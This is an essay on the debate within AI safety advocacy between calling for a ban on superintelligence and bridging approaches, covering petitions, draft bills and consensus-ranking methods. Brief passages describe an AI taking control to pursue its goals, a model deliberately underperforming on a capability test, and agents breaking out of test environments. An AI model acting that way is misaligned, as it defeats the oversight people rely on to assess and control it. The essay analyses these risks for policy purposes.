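# Calling for a Ban on AGI or Building Bridges: The Dispute over Messaging in AI Safety Advocacy

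## The two approaches and who holds them

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence believe that more advanced systems could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans, but they disagree about how to communicate this. Some want to call plainly and publicly for a law against building such systems. Others expect that demand to alienate the engineers, officials and foreign governments whose cooperation any restraint would require, and would rather examine the danger with them. This dispute over advocacy also involves deeper disagreements about how large the danger is and whether anyone can stop the race to build these systems.

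Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is far more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition central to the dispute, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills humanity, though surveys often combine it with the chance that people survive but permanently lose control. These terms have no agreed exact meaning, and part of the dispute stems from that.

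The argument that superintelligence would be fatal begins with how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system on huge amounts of data and see how it behaves, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Critics in a report by NHPR (2025) say this has made it harder to "align" AI, that is, to give it aims that fit human interests. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says this leads to entities smarter than humans that pursue their own goals, with no reliable method for making those goals compatible with ours. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so a system that could out-plan people would have reason to take control even if it bore them no ill will. Humanity might not get a second try. People who reject the conclusion usually reject one of these steps.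 Some think ordinary training already produces good enough aims, and others think developers will learn what they need from the weaker systems that come first. Bengio does not claim certainty, but he argues that with stakes this high, the burden of proof falls on whoever says there is nothing to worry about.

### What each side would say

Advocates of a ban message argue that anyone who believes AGI will probably kill everyone should say so plainly and call for a ban. They say that softer wording lets listeners conclude the danger is ordinary, and that no legislature will enact a ban nobody has asked for. They direct much of their criticism at allies. Leahy and Gabe, who want AGI development to stop, describe reasoning they kept hearing from safety researchers, investors and politicians. These people thought a halt would be best but infeasible, so they would argue for something feasible instead.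 They also thought extreme claims would damage their credibility, so they would be tactical about what they said, short of lying. Leahy and Gabe wrote to talk them out of this approach.

Even someone with no doubt about the danger can accept the strongest case for the bridging approach. A halt would have to hold across companies and countries, perhaps for decades, and the people now building AI are among those who would have to make it work. They will defend themselves if accused, but if they are invited to say what evidence would change their minds, they may endorse a restraint they would have fought if an opponent had proposed it.

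An advocate of each might put it like this:

| Listener | Ban message | Bridging approach |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at an AI company | "If your project succeeds, we will probably all die. You should stop, and the law should make you." | "What test result would make you want to stop, and whom would you have to convince?" |
| A legislator | "No company has the right to build this. Make it illegal, and get other countries to do the same." | "Would you host a session where the companies and their critics work out which risks they both accept as real?" |
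| A neighbour | "A few companies are building something that could kill your children. Ask your representative to ban it." | "I'm frightened by where this is going. How does it look to you?" |

### From the pause letter to the Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Nobody halted training, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that current systems are substantially more powerful than GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter made headlines but did not affect the industry's pace.

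Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, took a different approach and published a one-sentence statement that proposed no measures. It said that reducing the danger that AI might wipe out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI all signed. The statement remains about the nearest thing the field has to a bridging document, since it was signed both by people who wanted to halt AGI and by people who were building it. However, signing it did not commit a company to any action.

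The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a specific measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right. The statement has since passed 71,000 signatures. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have written a different statement but signed rather than quarrel over small differences. Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, but the companies' chief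 executives did not.

### Tegmark's two camps

The missing signatures mattered to the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Within days, he argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) that the new statement had separated two groups that could both support the 2023 sentence. He had offered the new statement to the head of every leading US AI company, and none had signed.

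Camp A, in his terms, wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that someone will build superintelligence regardless, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, so their own company or country should get there first. Camp B wants nobody to race, citing the risk of loss of control, tyranny or extinction. He thought the split also predicted policy views, with Camp A leaning towards voluntary commitments and Camp B wanting binding standards like those for medicines. Under these standards, companies could sell powerful tools they can control but could not build superintelligence until it met the requirements. When critics complained that the statement left its terms vague, he answered that legislators can work out definitions once the political will exists.

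The post drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a site where much of the AI safety community argues in public. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's alignment team, declined to sign. He objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, let alone a way to distinguish work on it from AI development in general. He also expected a prohibition to push development into secrecy, which he considers terrible for safety. He urged any OpenAI colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it, and said he didn't expect it to harm them professionally. Tegmark had mentioned someone at a leading company who had not signed for fear of such harm, and some replies pointed out that Barak could not speak for future employers. Another commenter, who had signed the 2023 sentence, would have accepted the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support, because people have opposed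 many good things, such as seat belts.

Other objections concerned the division itself. One commenter complained that it left out his position: try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and do not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. The commenter Raemon thought the distinction was real and worth tracking, but disliked the title because asking readers to pick a side helps create the sides. Someone replied that the real harm had come from vagueness, which grouped people trying to prevent superintelligence with people trying to build it. That reply has some force, because if two plans lead to opposite outcomes, it is unhelpful to use vocabulary that hides the difference. But it supports naming the disagreement, which Raemon did not oppose.

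A separate post, *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), tried to distinguish the two approaches without dividing people into camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make the transition go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can work on one and still want the other to succeed. The author, a pessimist about alignment who was moving to Plan 1, worried that asking "which side are you on?" would push sincere Plan 2 researchers closer to colleagues who had merely rationalised their wish to be first. The author also offered to spend hours with researchers on the other side comparing their pictures of the problem, and said the aim was not to persuade them.

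### The factions in autumn 2026

Tegmark's line is harder to draw now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei and Barak both signed. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but left open whether to use it, which probably explains why so many could agree. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by mid-September the heads of the largest AI companies were endorsing a slower pace outright, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

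Blunt messages reached a far larger audience over the same months. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) shows the post with 172 million views. A group called Irreplaceable then announced a walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United and the Women's March, neither of them an AI organisation. In November hundreds marched through London for a pause, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

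As the demand for a halt spread, a dispute opened among its supporters. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026), a blogger with long ties to the community, calls for a global pause and hopes it would last decades. If no pause comes, he wants the most safety-minded companies to stop together for as long as their lead over competitors allows and spend that time on alignment research. He uses the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that leaves no room for this fallback. Its holders say that a safety-minded company must stop now whatever its rivals do, and that its employees should quit. Alexander thinks this gives up the fallback for little or no gain in the chance of a pause.

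### Policy and messaging are separate questions

Tegmark's camps sort people by what they want done. How they talk about it is another matter, and the two vary independently.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios for AI development, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then attempt an international deal. Amodei had just called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, commends Amodei for writing his thoughts down and calls the essay a step in the right direction before listing "serious disagreements". Lifland is candid, in that he states his full belief about the danger and the remedy, but he is also courteous. Other supporters of a ban are reluctant to call for one in public. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* grew out of an attempt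 to collect signatures from safety researchers, some of whom agreed with the text but still declined to sign. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, is Lifland's opposite in both position and tone. He argues that slowing down would let adversaries catch up and, in Berkowitz's account, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily or else prove that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Barak also opposes a prohibition, but does so politely.

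The main advocacy groups are closer on policy than on style. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's organisation, wants an international halt, and the title of his book is typical of its style. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns for binding regulation of superintelligence. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes its method, which starts with advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians, more than a hundred of whom now back the campaign in the UK. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI has also worked with YouTube creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". These groups do form alliances, but seldom with AI companies. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA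 and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

PauseAI organises protests, forbids its members to break the law and tries to keep its message bipartisan. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes its US organising director, Felix de Simone, on AI developers: "we shouldn't trust industry". Stop AI is the most confrontational of the groups. Commenters under Tegmark's post placed it closest to the view that nobody should ever build superintelligence, whereas PauseAI would accept superintelligence once someone has shown it to be safe. OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist who was reportedly a senior Stop AI member. Both groups condemned violence.

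Policy think tanks mostly rely on expert advice, jobs in government and quiet lobbying, which Transformer calls the inside game. This work helped bring about President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some people who work this way distrust mass campaigning on principle. The policy writer Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". But people who work quietly can still share the campaigners' aims, and Lifland's position is similar to PauseAI's. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours falls somewhere in between. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) urges readers to tell friends candidly what they fear and to visit their representatives, but doesn't offer a slogan about a ban.

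Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest group to place. Two signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, Barak would not, and many signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Coxon, who worked on pretraining rather than safety, left and spoke more harshly than most campaigners. Researchers who go by the label "AI ethics" also favour regulation, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* explains that many of them regard AGI as science fiction or a distraction from present harms. Those researchers have little reason to care how anyone phrases a demand to ban AGI.

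Most of the money has gone to the quieter side. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* estimates that far more funding goes into making an AI race survivable than into stopping it. In the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety. Gates founded one of the grassroots groups, and those groups wrote most of the roundup's entries about themselves.

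## What a call to ban AGI asks for

People who use the slogan "Ban AGI" may want different laws. Some want AGI never to be built, while others want companies to wait until they can show that it is safe, and would be glad to see it built then. The slogan also doesn't specify which systems the law would cover, and anyone drafting the law will probably find that harder to settle.

### Four demands under one slogan

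A permanent ban has no end date and no test for lifting it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill of this kind in September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. A later Congress could still repeal such a law, as it could any other.

A conditional ban stays in force until a specified condition is met, a fixed-length pause ends on a set date, and licensing lets a developer proceed with a particular system once a regulator approves it. The main practical difference is that if nobody acts, the ban continues, the pause expires, and the unapproved system stays prohibited.

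| Demand | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Repeal by a later legislature | The ban continues |
| Conditional ban | Its stated conditions | The ban continues |
| Fixed-length pause | The calendar | Development resumes |
| Licensing | A regulator's approval of one system | That system stays unapproved |

Under a fixed pause, those who want more time have to persuade others, while under the other three proposals, those who want to build do. If a licence requires proof that a superintelligent system will stay under control, and nobody knows how to supply that proof, licensing forbids everything a ban would, even though it sounds like the mildest of the proposals. Developers can still support it more easily than a ban, because they know what they have to work on. Licensing also gives the decision to officials, who could grant approval on weaker evidence than the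 public or most scientists would accept.

Real proposals mix these demands. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, considers some of the same controls without a ban. It lists gaps in how Britain regulates AI, including safety evidence before release, controls on training and a "power to stop".

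People also use the labels loosely. The Center for AI Safety called the *Statement on Superintelligence* a "moratorium", although its text uses the word "prohibition". Another bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes both the six-month pause letter of 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* to support a halt to building data centres, although neither called for one.

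In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "superintelligence" includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system that only matches people is AGI on most definitions, so the bill would ban AGI as well. Voters who support it with a far more powerful machine in mind may be surprised that it also covers human-level systems.

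### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted before two conditions were met. Scientists would have to agree broadly that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the project would also need "strong public buy-in".

The scientific condition uses the words "will be done", so a proof that somebody could in principle build a safe superintelligence would not meet it. Scientists would have to agree about the project actually going ahead, and their judgment would have to cover the people running it. The statement does not specify which scientists count or how broad the consensus must be. Researchers can sign it whether they expect agreement within ten years or never.

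The public condition makes public consent a requirement separate from expert approval. Even if every scientist were satisfied, the prohibition would stand until the public wanted superintelligence built. The phrase "not lifted before" sets only a minimum, so governments could keep the ban for other reasons even after both conditions were met.

The statement therefore calls for a conditional ban with vague conditions, which is reasonable for a petition. A legislature that turned it into law would have to specify who certifies the consensus and how to measure buy-in.

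### Why advocates want so few words

Ishual and Mateusz Bagiński, who tried to collect safety researchers' signatures, explained why they wanted a single plain sentence. They argued that people who have never followed AI would be astonished to learn how many researchers want superintelligence banned, but will not piece this together from forum posts. Such people might remember a sentence and repeat it to someone else.

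The signatures matter as much as the wording, because the aim is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when people know it, know that others know it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a majority can hold a view but stay quiet because each member believes few others share it. Ishual and Bagiński compare the situation to a burning house whose occupants all want to leave but have not told each other. A signed list shows each researcher that colleagues agree and gives politicians something to cite. It can also help long after publication. Ishual still found the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement useful in conversation two years after it appeared.

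Short messages bother some careful people. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which jacobjacob arranged and published in 2023, Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, talks with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles had taken a sign reading "Careful Now" to one protest, partly because he couldn't think of anything else he fully believed that would fit on a sign. He thought any given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, and said it felt almost dishonest to shout for one.

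Elmore answered that a slogan like "Pause AI" can be correct without specifying how long the pause should last or who would enforce it. In advocacy, she said, you can "push in a direction rather than to precise coordinates". She also thought that audiences take away a message more general than the policy, which is that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution ordinary people can support.

Miles also worried that a listener could take "Pause AI" to cover every kind of AI, including narrow systems that would save lives. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause both development and deployment, because she wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe. By the end she was describing her aim as "pause AI until it's safe", which is a conditional ban. Someone who knows only the slogan might reasonably expect a pause with an end date.

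I would not call her slogan false, but the exchange shows where her defence runs out.

Leaving out detail is harmless when the speaker would accept every version of the policy a listener might imagine. Elmore finds most versions of a pause acceptable. Miles doesn't, so the same two-word slogan is riskier for him to shout.

Elmore had learned from experience that longer messages are no safer than shorter ones. She had organised a protest against Meta publishing its model weights, the files that let anyone run a model. She thought the message was simple, but some people found it too technical, and someone on Twitter implied that it was racist towards foreign companies.

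### Researchers who agreed and would not sign

Some people who declined to sign Ishual and Bagiński's statement said its terms were ambiguous. The two organisers replied that any sentence short enough for the public will lose some nuance, and that changing a word means going back to everyone who has already signed. Signers can publish their caveats elsewhere. This works if the sentence only has to convey that many researchers want the race stopped, but if signers disagree about which systems they want banned, the list overstates their agreement. The Center for AI Safety's sentence was also open to interpretation. Ishual reports that a policymaker said it did not clearly call for international cooperation, and concedes that it could be read as a request for more research funding.

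Others objected that the statement had no mechanism for lifting the ban. Ishual and Bagiński answered that every ban has one by default, because politicians can repeal it once scientists and the public come to favour repeal. They wanted a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They are right that a ban can be repealed, but the objection was partly about delay, and they admit that bans can outlast their reasons, giving nuclear power as an example. A researcher who expects great benefits from safe superintelligence has reason to want the statement to say how the ban could be lifted. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does this in under twenty words, so brevity is a weak reason for leaving it out. One commenter suggested an even simpler change, asking for "some form of global ban or pause".

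A third group felt that policy lay outside their expertise. The reply was that nobody was asking them to choose the date of a pause, that policymakers need clear signals from experts, and that silence also influences the outcome. This is about half right. An alignment researcher can say with authority that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. But the same researcher may know no more than a well-read layperson about whether a ban would hold in China or drive the work into secret laboratories. Researchers are entitled to sign as citizens, but their signatures carry weight because they are experts, and readers will not separate the two roles. A statement could separate them by giving the technical judgement first and then saying what the signers want done about it.

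The worry about limited political capital is the hardest to settle. People who raised it feared that the safety community could make only so many large demands before officials stopped listening, and some wanted to save those demands for after a catastrophe. Ishual and Bagiński said that a crisis only helps those who have prepared for it, and that well-funded opponents would fill any silence. They offered to let nervous researchers sign on condition that enough others did. That offer addresses the fear of standing alone, but three hundred signatures arriving together do not help if the demand itself damages the whole community's credibility. Their answer depends on a prediction about how officials react, which they supported with reasons but no evidence.

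One commenter thought the advocates should have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign, drafted a statement from the answers, and revised it until nobody had a major objection, instead of writing the statement first and then asking for signatures. The commenter believed the Center for AI Safety had worked this way. Another person, who had been quietly circulating the *Statement on Superintelligence*, said its organisers had secured some of the major signatories before circulating the text further.

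This is good advice for getting signatures, and following it would have revealed the missing exit clause early. But a drafter who has to satisfy more people is likely to demand less. The 2023 sentence that the heads of the AI companies signed, for example, proposed no measures. Someone who wants to show that researchers support a ban in particular has to keep the word "ban" in the sentence.

### The objection from law

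A statute has to define what it bans more precisely than a petition does. Katalina Hernández, in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, objects to proposals that define the banned technology as any AI that could lead to human extinction. If a law applied only after extinction, nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants the law to forbid specific earlier steps, as other laws do. European data protection law, for instance, lets regulators fine a company for poor security before any breach has happened.

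When TsviBT, a LessWrong writer, asked whether vague definitions are really a problem, given that courts use them all the time, Hernández replied that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter but might not survive a comparable mistake about AGI. She also expected companies to exploit any vagueness. They already arrange their taxes to stop just short of evasion, and if the penalty for crossing the line is a fine, they can treat it as a business cost.

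Her argument about timing is decisive against a law that forbids *causing* extinction. It is weaker against one that forbids building a system that *could* cause it, because the law often punishes dangerous conduct before it does harm. Drink-driving, for example, is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. Police can enforce that law because it sets a blood alcohol limit, so they do not have to prove that a particular driver would have crashed. A ban on dangerous AI needs a comparable test, so the difficulty is still serious, but it is more about proof than timing.

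Nuclear arms control offers a model for a ban. Hernández points out that nuclear agreements use quantities inspectors can look for, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Aaron Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, draws on the same history for a proposed treaty and notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries without nuclear weapons keep nuclear power as compensation. An AI treaty could offer a similar bargain by allowing useful, limited systems.

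Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to plutonium, and it is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. One campaign proposal would forbid any run above 10^25 operations. It would also forbid models with more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and any model likely to score over 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Regulators can estimate computing power before a run begins because they can count the chips. But engineers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, whereas 8 kg of plutonium makes roughly the same bomb every year. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable systems over time, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also forbid harmless ones. Hernández expects policymakers to choose computing limits because they are easy to measure, and expects companies to find ways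 around them.

She would rather measure abilities, and suggests that a law might, for example, forbid systems that can copy themselves, gather resources at scale or systematically deceive people. This gets closer to the actual danger, but nobody can test a system until it is at least partly trained.

### One training run under different rules

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 100 days on 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips do 2 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 1.7 × 10^26 over the whole run.

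A rule against AI that causes human extinction could never be enforced, because a company breaks it only if its model kills everyone, and then no one is left to prosecute. Changing "causes" to "could cause" at least lets a prosecutor go to court before the training run starts. But the prosecutor's expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the company's expert at one in ten thousand, and the judge would have to choose between them without a model to examine.

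Now suppose the law requires the company to run twenty supervised trials every 20 days, testing whether the model can copy itself to a new server and keep running there without help. If the model succeeds at least twice, training must stop. On days 20 and 40 the model fails every trial. On day 60 it succeeds three times, so the company has to stop with 40 days of training left, and the judge needs only the test records to confirm this.

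This is a large improvement, but the rule did not prevent the ability from appearing at some point between day 40 and day 60, when nobody was testing for it. A company might also train its model to fail this one test while leaving related skills intact, or a model might do badly on purpose. A limit of 10^25 operations would have avoided these problems, because the regulator could have refused permission at the outset, and an unapproved run would have exceeded the limit on its sixth day. But it would have missed a rival who reached the same ability with slightly less than a tenth of the computing power that the company had used by day 60, since a tenth is about 10^25 operations.

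Because the two kinds of rule have different weaknesses, a sensible law would probably use a computing limit to decide which training runs need permission and ability tests to decide which must stop.

### What the British bill would forbid

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill does combine them. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, which is campaigning for it, wrote the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

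The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system by the harm it could do, without mentioning intelligence. Such a system "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report on the bill by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes nearly identical wording. ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* described systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". On an ordinary reading, a prosecutor would have had to show all three abilities, whereas the bill's only test is whether a system could defeat the state.

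On its own, that would leave the judge with duelling experts again. The bill gets round this by also regulating what it calls precursors, which come in three kinds:

- **Resources**, which must include computing power. The government would register major suppliers, who would have to record their customers.
- **Skills**, which must include breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. In each case the system must be able to act without meaningful human direction.
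- **Accelerants**, which must include automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do a substantial part of the work of improving AI and set or shape its direction without human approval at each stage.

It would be a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or with reckless disregard for the risk. If a developer's work materially improved one of the four listed skills, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. Deliberately pursuing automated AI research would be a crime even if superintelligence was not close. If the company in the example had started its run for that purpose, it could have been guilty on the first day. The self-copying test would matter less because self-copying is not a listed skill, although breaking into someone else's server to do it would count as one.

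Hernández's fear that companies would treat fines as a business cost applies less to this bill. Individuals could face life imprisonment, companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would order the model destroyed. The bill provides only part of what she wanted on definitions. It names the skills but leaves ministers to set the thresholds, so much of its reach would depend on regulations that nobody has written. An improvement counts as "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase.

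The bill could affect work on today's AI models as well as future systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and got into government systems. If regulators treated such break-ins as evidence of the first listed skill, companies improving today's models could be committing an offence unless they took precautions to hold that skill back.

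The draft contains no conditions for lifting the ban and no expiry date. Neither the intended benefits of the work nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. Even a company that had solved the problem of control would need Parliament to change the law before it could build a system with these powers. This makes the ban permanent in the sense used above, and stricter than the conditional ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The ban would cover only activity carried out or directed in Britain, so the draft would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide agreement.

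UK ministers oppose Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they were exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, but such bills very rarely pass without government support. The bill's next debate was scheduled for 13 November, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

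## What a bridging approach asks for

Advocates of a bridging approach ask people who disagree about AI to work out together which dangers they all take seriously, what evidence would settle their other disputes, and which restraints they could all accept. Unlike the campaigners behind the British bill, they have no bill whose passage would show that they had succeeded.

The idea comes from research on social media and public consultation. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use the word "bridging" for whatever increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides" and so makes room for cooperation, deliberation or productive conflict. They object that social media feeds rank posts by the clicks and comments they attract, which gives politicians and journalists a reason to be inflammatory. They want feeds, consultation software and human facilitators to direct attention towards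 things that people on both sides of a divide value. They mention transformative AI as one of the problems that divided societies will struggle to handle, but they are not writing about campaigns to stop it.

### Compromise, politeness, lobbying and silence

Bridging looks for statements that each side believes, or comes to believe after hearing the other. This differs from compromise, in which each side gives up something it wants. If campaigners want a permanent ban and companies want no limits, a two-year pause is a compromise, and both sides may resent it. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that they do not want to move everyone to the centre. People can still disagree after a successful session, but they understand better what they disagree about.

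Bridging differs from politeness, which is a matter of tone. Lifland criticised Amodei's essay courteously, but he could have done so without asking Amodei anything. A bridging session may get heated, because the participants have to raise their disagreements.

Bridging has to include the people who would object, though it can still happen in private, as peace talks often do. Lobbyists, by contrast, try to move an official towards a position they already hold, and the people who would object may never hear about the meeting.

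Most importantly, bridging should not require silence about extinction, because ban advocates mainly complain that their quieter colleagues hide what they believe. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can say so at the start of a joint session, and the others need to hear it to understand the disagreement. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement mentioned extinction, and company heads still signed it. But a joint statement leaves out whatever one side rejects, so campaigners who want to stay candid have to keep stating their own views as well.

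### Counting support across groups

Suppose 200 people vote on two statements. Group A has 160 people who are worried about AGI, and group B has 40 people who work at AI companies.

| Statement | Group A (160) | Group B (40) | All 200 | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Governments should ban AGI." | 90% (144 people) | 10% (4 people) | 74% (148 people) | 10% |
| "Companies and their critics should jointly investigate whether AGI can be controlled." | 65% (104 people) | 70% (28 people) | 66% (132 people) | 65% |

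The ban wins by 16 people if we compare total support, but the joint inquiry wins by 65% to 10% if we compare each proposal's support in whichever group favours it less.

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) call the second method max-min agreement. The score of a statement *s* is the smallest value of *a*(*s*, *G*) across all the groups, where *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with *s*. The statement with the highest score ranks first. Because the formula uses shares, a group's influence doesn't depend on its size. Group B would have as much influence with 4 members as with 40, which is one reason critics say that bridging gives the companies a veto.

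The 74% is the relevant total for a legislator who wants to know whether voters would back a ban. But if the ban can't work unless engineers report honestly what their systems can do, the 10% is a serious problem. How serious depends on how much information the law could compel from people who think it is a mistake.

Cross-group ranking can favor statements that commit nobody to anything. "AI should benefit humanity" might win the support of 98% of each group and beat both statements in the table. Ovadya and Thorburn foresaw this problem and worried that a feed ranked this way would fill up with cat videos. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field test on X, Facebook and Reddit, researchers limited the problem by promoting only civic posts that both sides valued. A bridging process for AI would need a similar filter, such as a rule that every statement must name something a signer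 would do differently. The joint-inquiry statement might not pass, because a company could join the inquiry and keep building.

Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. Community Notes, the feature that lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts, avoids this by inferring the political divide from users' ratings. Its algorithm predicts each rating from how generous the rater usually is, how well the note does in general, and how closely the note's slant matches the rater's. If people on the left rate a note highly and people on the right rate it poorly, the algorithm attributes the high ratings to slant, and the note's general score stays low. X publishes only notes with a high general score. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, reports that users of varied politics found notes chosen this way more helpful than those chosen by a method without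 bridging. This is good evidence that the ranking finds statements both sides like, but it doesn't show that reading them makes the sides trust each other.

Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues used both methods in a much harder setting, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. In each dialogue, participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. An algorithm picked out the statements with support on every side, and a language model condensed them into a short list for a final vote. The joint dialogue produced ten statements, five of them addressed to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with each statement. So people in a bitter conflict can agree on real demands as well as platitudes.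 But these participants were already committed to peace, and the organisers had few opportunities for controlled comparisons because they aimed to support peace efforts, not to do research. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a session of safety researchers from companies and campaign groups, who also start with much in common.

### The argument from enmity

Bridging might be worth trying simply because it could produce agreements. Some of its supporters also think that the alternative does active harm. The researcher Andrew Critch, who runs a company called Encultured AI and works part-time at a Berkeley centre for AI safety, had already asked for more empathy and less vilification of OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Three years later, Critch (2026), in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, set out a causal chain:

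1. Some people who warn about AI present other parties as enemies of each other.
2. This makes those parties more likely to become enemies, or to stay enemies.
3. Enemies are more likely to fight than to look for an arrangement that suits both.
4. Such fights make catastrophe more likely, including human extinction.

Critch distinguishes enmity from conflict. Two parties in conflict may be working hard on a solution, whereas enemies mostly don't look for one, and each believes the other is acting in bad faith.

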